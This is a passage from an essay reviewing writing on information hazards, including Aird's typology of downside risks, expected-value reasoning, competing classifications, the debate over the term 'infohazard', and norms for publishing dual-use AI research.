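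Secrecy also caused confusion. Johnson describes a week in which people online speculated that major encryption methods were completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. This resembles the drift towards salience described in Convergence's post on memetic downside risks, although some of the speculation was probably guesswork and not a distortion of anything the companies or the government had said. A fuller statement at the start might have prevented some of the alarm without revealing the methods.

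Anthropic and OpenAI also argue against stopping such research, saying that American laboratories are not the only ones and that early discovery gives defenders time. Both companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The two separate discoveries give their argument some support, but they came from American companies, so they are poor evidence of how close foreign laboratories are.

### Four attitudes to possible harm

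Anyone who has identified a risk still has to decide how much weight to give it. *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* (Aird, 2020) compares four attitudes. For example, someone might have the chance to give an interview about AI safety. The interview could bring capable people into the field, or the journalist could make the topic sound like the plot of *The Terminator*.

Someone with the unconcerned attitude means well and accepts the interview without worrying about harm. Someone with the harm-avoidance attitude declines because the interview could do damage, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Someone with the compliance attitude asks whether others would consider the interview acceptable. Aird favours the pure expected value attitude, which is to choose whatever has the highest expected value.

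The case for this is fairly strong. Good intentions don't prevent a bad article. Declining has downsides too, because the journalist may interview somebody less careful. Colleagues who disapprove of interviews may know something important, but an expected value estimate can include their opinion as evidence about the likely effects. Making the estimate may also reveal a better option, such as agreeing to the interview only if the journalist lets the person check quotations. People who believe that some harms are wrong however large the benefits will still reject the "pure" part.

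A reader objected in the comments that people who estimate expected value will tend to choose harmful actions. For example, if nine options are all really worth −1, someone estimating their values with some error might get −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. These estimates are right on average, but the person will only seriously consider the options that look good, and will probably choose the one that seems to be worth 3. This can happen even if the person isn't an optimist. The reader added that confirmation bias would then strengthen the person's belief in the chosen option.

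Aird compared the argument to the unilateralist's curse, except that one person judges many options instead of many people judging one. He replied that it is a reason to correct the estimates but still use expected value. One standard correction moves each estimate partway towards the average for similar options. If only a quarter of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences, the option that seemed worth 3 gets a corrected value of −1 + 0.25 × (3 − (−1)), or 0. In the reader's example there are no real differences, so the corrected value is −1 and the person should do nothing.

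The reader also argued that unforeseen effects are more often harmful than helpful, because random disturbances harm most systems. Aird thought this plausible, but pointed out that it would make many actions bad without necessarily making people overrate them. Other biases, such as a preference for the status quo, could make people too cautious. He doubted that theory alone could settle which way people err on balance. He accepted that, if people do tend to overrate their own projects, it could be unwise to recommend the expected value attitude without warning them about the bias.

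## How the typology was received and used

Aird's map received 23 points from readers' votes on LessWrong and no comments. According to LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, the other four posts in the sequence all had comments by August 2026, though two had slightly fewer points than the map. People can use a diagram without voting or commenting, so these numbers are weak evidence of how useful readers found it.

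Nonlinear, a new incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, gave a more direct judgement. It wanted to understand information hazards before launching any projects, so Corey Wood read the literature during a summer internship. In December 2021, Nonlinear published the results on the EA Forum as *We summarized the top info hazard articles and made a prioritized reading list*. The list is a spreadsheet of 85 sources, 35 of which Nonlinear rated from 0 to 10 for priority.

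| Post | Points on LessWrong | Comments | Nonlinear's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What are information hazards?* | 41 | 15 | 8 |
| *Memetic downside risks* | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| *Mapping downside risks and information hazards* | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* | 18 | 4 | 10 |

Of the five posts, the one with the sharing rule had the fewest points but the highest priority, which only Shevlane and Dafoe's paper matched. Wood called the map "Not very useful for thinking about info hazards in a practical sense", and only four sources scored lower than the map.

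These are one intern's ratings for one organisation. 80,000 Hours' guide to accidental harm also got a 1, probably because Nonlinear wanted advice specifically about information. But the remark about the map seems fair. Wood also noticed a gap in the sharing rule, which includes the option of sharing information with a chosen few. Wood asked how to choose them and whether this would unfairly exclude others.

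### Links to the posts

LessWrong lists 16 posts and 11 comments that link to Convergence Analysis's *What are information hazards?*. The latest is from April 2023. Five of the posts are the rest of the sequence and the introduction's copy on the EA Forum. Others are also by Aird, such as one on differential progress, the idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. So in some of the links, Aird is referring readers to his own definition. One reader thanked him for the post because people sent to Bostrom's paper may not read it.

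The EA Forum's page on information hazards also recommends Aird's February 2020 collection of earlier sources. Wood's spreadsheet includes the collection too, and in it Wood follows Aird's advice on which footnotes to read in one of Bostrom's other papers.

The map came up in a discussion of Kosoy's *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020), which urged alignment researchers to agree on what to do with results that could also make AI more capable. Kosoy wanted criteria for publication, people to ask for advice, and a procedure for dangerous results, including whom to tell and whether to run experiments in secret. A reader replied that plenty had already been written, and linked to the map and the sharing rule as examples. Kosoy skimmed the suggested reading and thought it potentially valuable but short of concrete guidelines, a criticism that is right about the map and mostly right about the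 rule.

### More practical classifications

Bradshaw (2020) observed in *Information hazards: a very simple typology* that everyone who looks into information hazards seems to end up with their own typology. His has three types, adapted from the researcher Anders Sandberg. A capability hazard, such as instructions for a nuclear weapon, gives other people new or better ways to harm you or what you value. A direct hazard, such as news that a loved one died painfully, harms the person who has the information. A mindset hazard is true information that leads people to act badly because of their other beliefs or biases.

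Bradshaw sorts information by how it could do harm, while Aird sorts effects by whether anyone intended them. Bradshaw's approach is more useful to someone deciding what to do with a finding, because different kinds of harm need different remedies. For example, a doctor can ask a patient before sharing a distressing test result, but asking first would not stop terrorists from misusing a bomb design.

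The three types overlap, as Bradshaw admits, and mindset hazards are especially controversial. Anyone who calls a fact a mindset hazard claims both that it is true and that people will act badly on it. People who act on it usually deny that they are acting badly, and people who agree that the actions are bad often deny that the fact is true. One alleged example is the claim that HIV does not spread very efficiently.

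*Bioinfohazards* (2019), by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, addresses biological research. Wood gave it a 9. According to Nonlinear's summary, its main categories depend on whether someone learns a general idea or the details of carrying it out, and on whether that person is malicious or careless. For example, if a biologist notices that a common technique could make a virus more dangerous, announcing this would give the idea to people who had not thought of it, while publishing the method would help people who had the idea but lacked the skill. Both harms would go in the bottom right box of Aird's map, but separating them lets the biologist see which part to withhold.

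Sometimes the idea for an attack is more dangerous than the knowledge of how to carry it out. People could have poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, for a long time, but a spate of poisonings began only after the possibility was publicised. Gregory Lewis, who has written on information hazards in biotechnology, points out that a typical criminal is not a mastermind and may pick up an idea he would not have had himself. So an idea is not safe to publish just because a clever attacker would have thought of it anyway.

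Crawford and colleagues also write that secrecy slows research, prevents people working on separate parts of a project from seeing what the whole is for, and leads talented newcomers and funders to avoid a field that looks empty. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Readers of Kosoy's post discussed a 1979 case in which the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already published some of the supposed secrets. The attempt to censor the article also led people to conclude that it was at least partly correct.

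It is hard to know how often the Streisand effect occurs. Bradshaw found that most accounts of it reuse the same ten or so examples, and successful suppression leaves no public cases to count. His impression was that most attempts to control information do not cause a major public reaction. The other costs of secrecy are also easy to overlook because they build up slowly. Aird's map can include all these costs, but only if the analyst treats keeping quiet as an action and maps its effects too.

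80,000 Hours' guide covers how well-meant projects of any kind can go wrong and how to avoid this, so it can help people think of entries for the bottom right box.

### The dispute over the word "infohazard"

Aird used "information hazard" for risks to anyone, and treated harm to the person who learns the information as only one kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on AI risk, disagreed with this usage in a July 2022 post called *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. His proposal would exclude the cases that worried Aird most, such as instructions for biological weapons.

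Some writers call such information an "exfohazard" because the danger comes from letting it out. LessWrong's page lists three posts with the word in their titles, two by Thane Ruthenis from 2022 and 2023 and a third from 2025 that also uses "infohazard". A separate word is useful because, when somebody refuses to explain an idea on the grounds that it is an "infohazard", the listener cannot tell whether the speaker is protecting the listener or protecting everyone else from what the listener might do with it.

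The best argument for Aird's usage is that it follows Bostrom's original definition, which covers harm to people who never had the information. A broad term is also useful because both cases raise the same question of whether to share something true that could hurt somebody. LessWrong's definition remains broad. Its examples are an easy formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm.

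It seems best to keep the broad term and use narrower ones where it matters who would be harmed. Changing the meaning of "infohazard" would make Bostrom's paper and much of the later literature harder to follow. But new terms are not always adopted. A 2020 proposal for a separate name for one kind of information hazard did not seem to be widely accepted when Wood reviewed it.

Another reader had complained that "hazard" was too strong for trivial harms. Aird agreed that it sounded strong but saw no need for another word, because the same mechanisms can operate on a small scale and he rarely wanted to discuss trivial harms anyway.

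Jessica Taylor objects to the concept as well as the word in her December 2021 post, *"Infohazard" is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept*. On LessWrong, "conflict theory" usually means explaining disagreements by opposed interests rather than honest mistakes. The description fits many information hazards. A weapon's blueprint is dangerous largely because someone may want to use the weapon, and a government may call a fact hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

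Information can cause harm even when no one's interests conflict. For example, a laboratory might follow published instructions and accidentally release a virus, or someone might spoil a film by revealing its plot. Where interests do conflict, Aird's distinction between actor and analyst at least requires people to specify whose values they are using.

### What AI researchers should publish

The discussion under Kosoy's post produced a fairly precise test for publication. In general, a new result should have a better ratio of alignment to capability than the research it displaces. One reader imagined a race in which AI alignment has to reach a certain level before AI capabilities reach a dangerous one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rest of the world adds 10 units of capability and one of alignment each year, and that a new result would add 10 units of capability and two of alignment.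 Publishing it brings the dangerous level a year closer, which loses one unit of alignment, but the result adds two, so publication is worthwhile.

Kosoy pointed out that any estimate of lost alignment work must include the researcher's own future work. If the researcher would normally add five units of alignment a year and almost no capability, losing a year means losing six units in total. The result adds only two units, so it should stay unpublished. Kosoy also argued that if progress is partly random and the average direction of research leads to failure, moving faster in that direction leaves less time for a lucky success.

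The test is clearer than a general instruction to weigh benefits and harms, but nobody can measure alignment or capability in such units. Other advice in the discussion was easier to follow. One reader recommended talking to senior colleagues before publishing, so that the person with the lowest standards does not decide alone. The reader also suggested publishing some mildly risky results without publicity, because few people read most AI papers.

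Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal infohazard policy in July 2022. Conjecture said that very few earlier posts had tried to turn the discussion of infohazards into a policy people could follow. A reader found that the policy mostly described a process and left project leads and a coordinator to judge what was hazardous. Conjecture thanked eight people outside the company for comments, including Kosoy and Yudkowsky, but none of the people behind the Convergence posts. They could still have influenced the policy, but there is no good reason to assume so.

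In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner addressed a question closely related to counterfactual rarity. He argued that an alignment researcher's contribution to AI capabilities can be more than negligible, even though thousands of people already work on making AI more capable. His example was research on robustness, which helps AI systems cope with unusual inputs. A leading conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that work. Most of those papers were about present-day applications, and Steiner guessed that the effective number of competitors working on robustness relevant to superintelligent AI was only about ten.

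That figure is very uncertain, but the reasoning would improve Convergence's rule. The rule should consider how many people are likely to make the same discovery, which may be far fewer than the number who work in the field.

One of Steiner's readers worried that secrecy could backfire by leaving safety researchers unprepared for advances that capabilities researchers were discussing openly, but still thought existing infohazard policies were right on balance. Another reader recommended Aird's *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, a separate post from March 2020.

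The EA Forum's page lists more recent posts on related questions. In December 2023, Roman Leventov urged people assessing AI safety agendas to consider downside risk. In February 2025, Miles Kodama suggested that people consider keeping their threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) private. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt discussed when it is important not to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, given AI's growing capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Mordechai Rorvig asked whether research into self-improving AI was becoming a safety hazard, and in March Sophie Kim wrote about the problem of open weights.

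These posts share Convergence's concerns, but this doesn't show that Convergence influenced them. None of them is among the recorded links to *What are information hazards?*, the latest of which is from April 2023. Even Leventov's use of "downside risk" is weak evidence of influence, since the phrase is common in finance.

Some of the newer questions also fit the older classifications badly. The numbers that make up an open-weight model are data, so releasing them could be a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. But someone who downloads the model gets a tool that can answer many questions, including some its developers never thought to test. The developers therefore have to judge what the model could help people do, which is harder than judging a single genome or blueprint.
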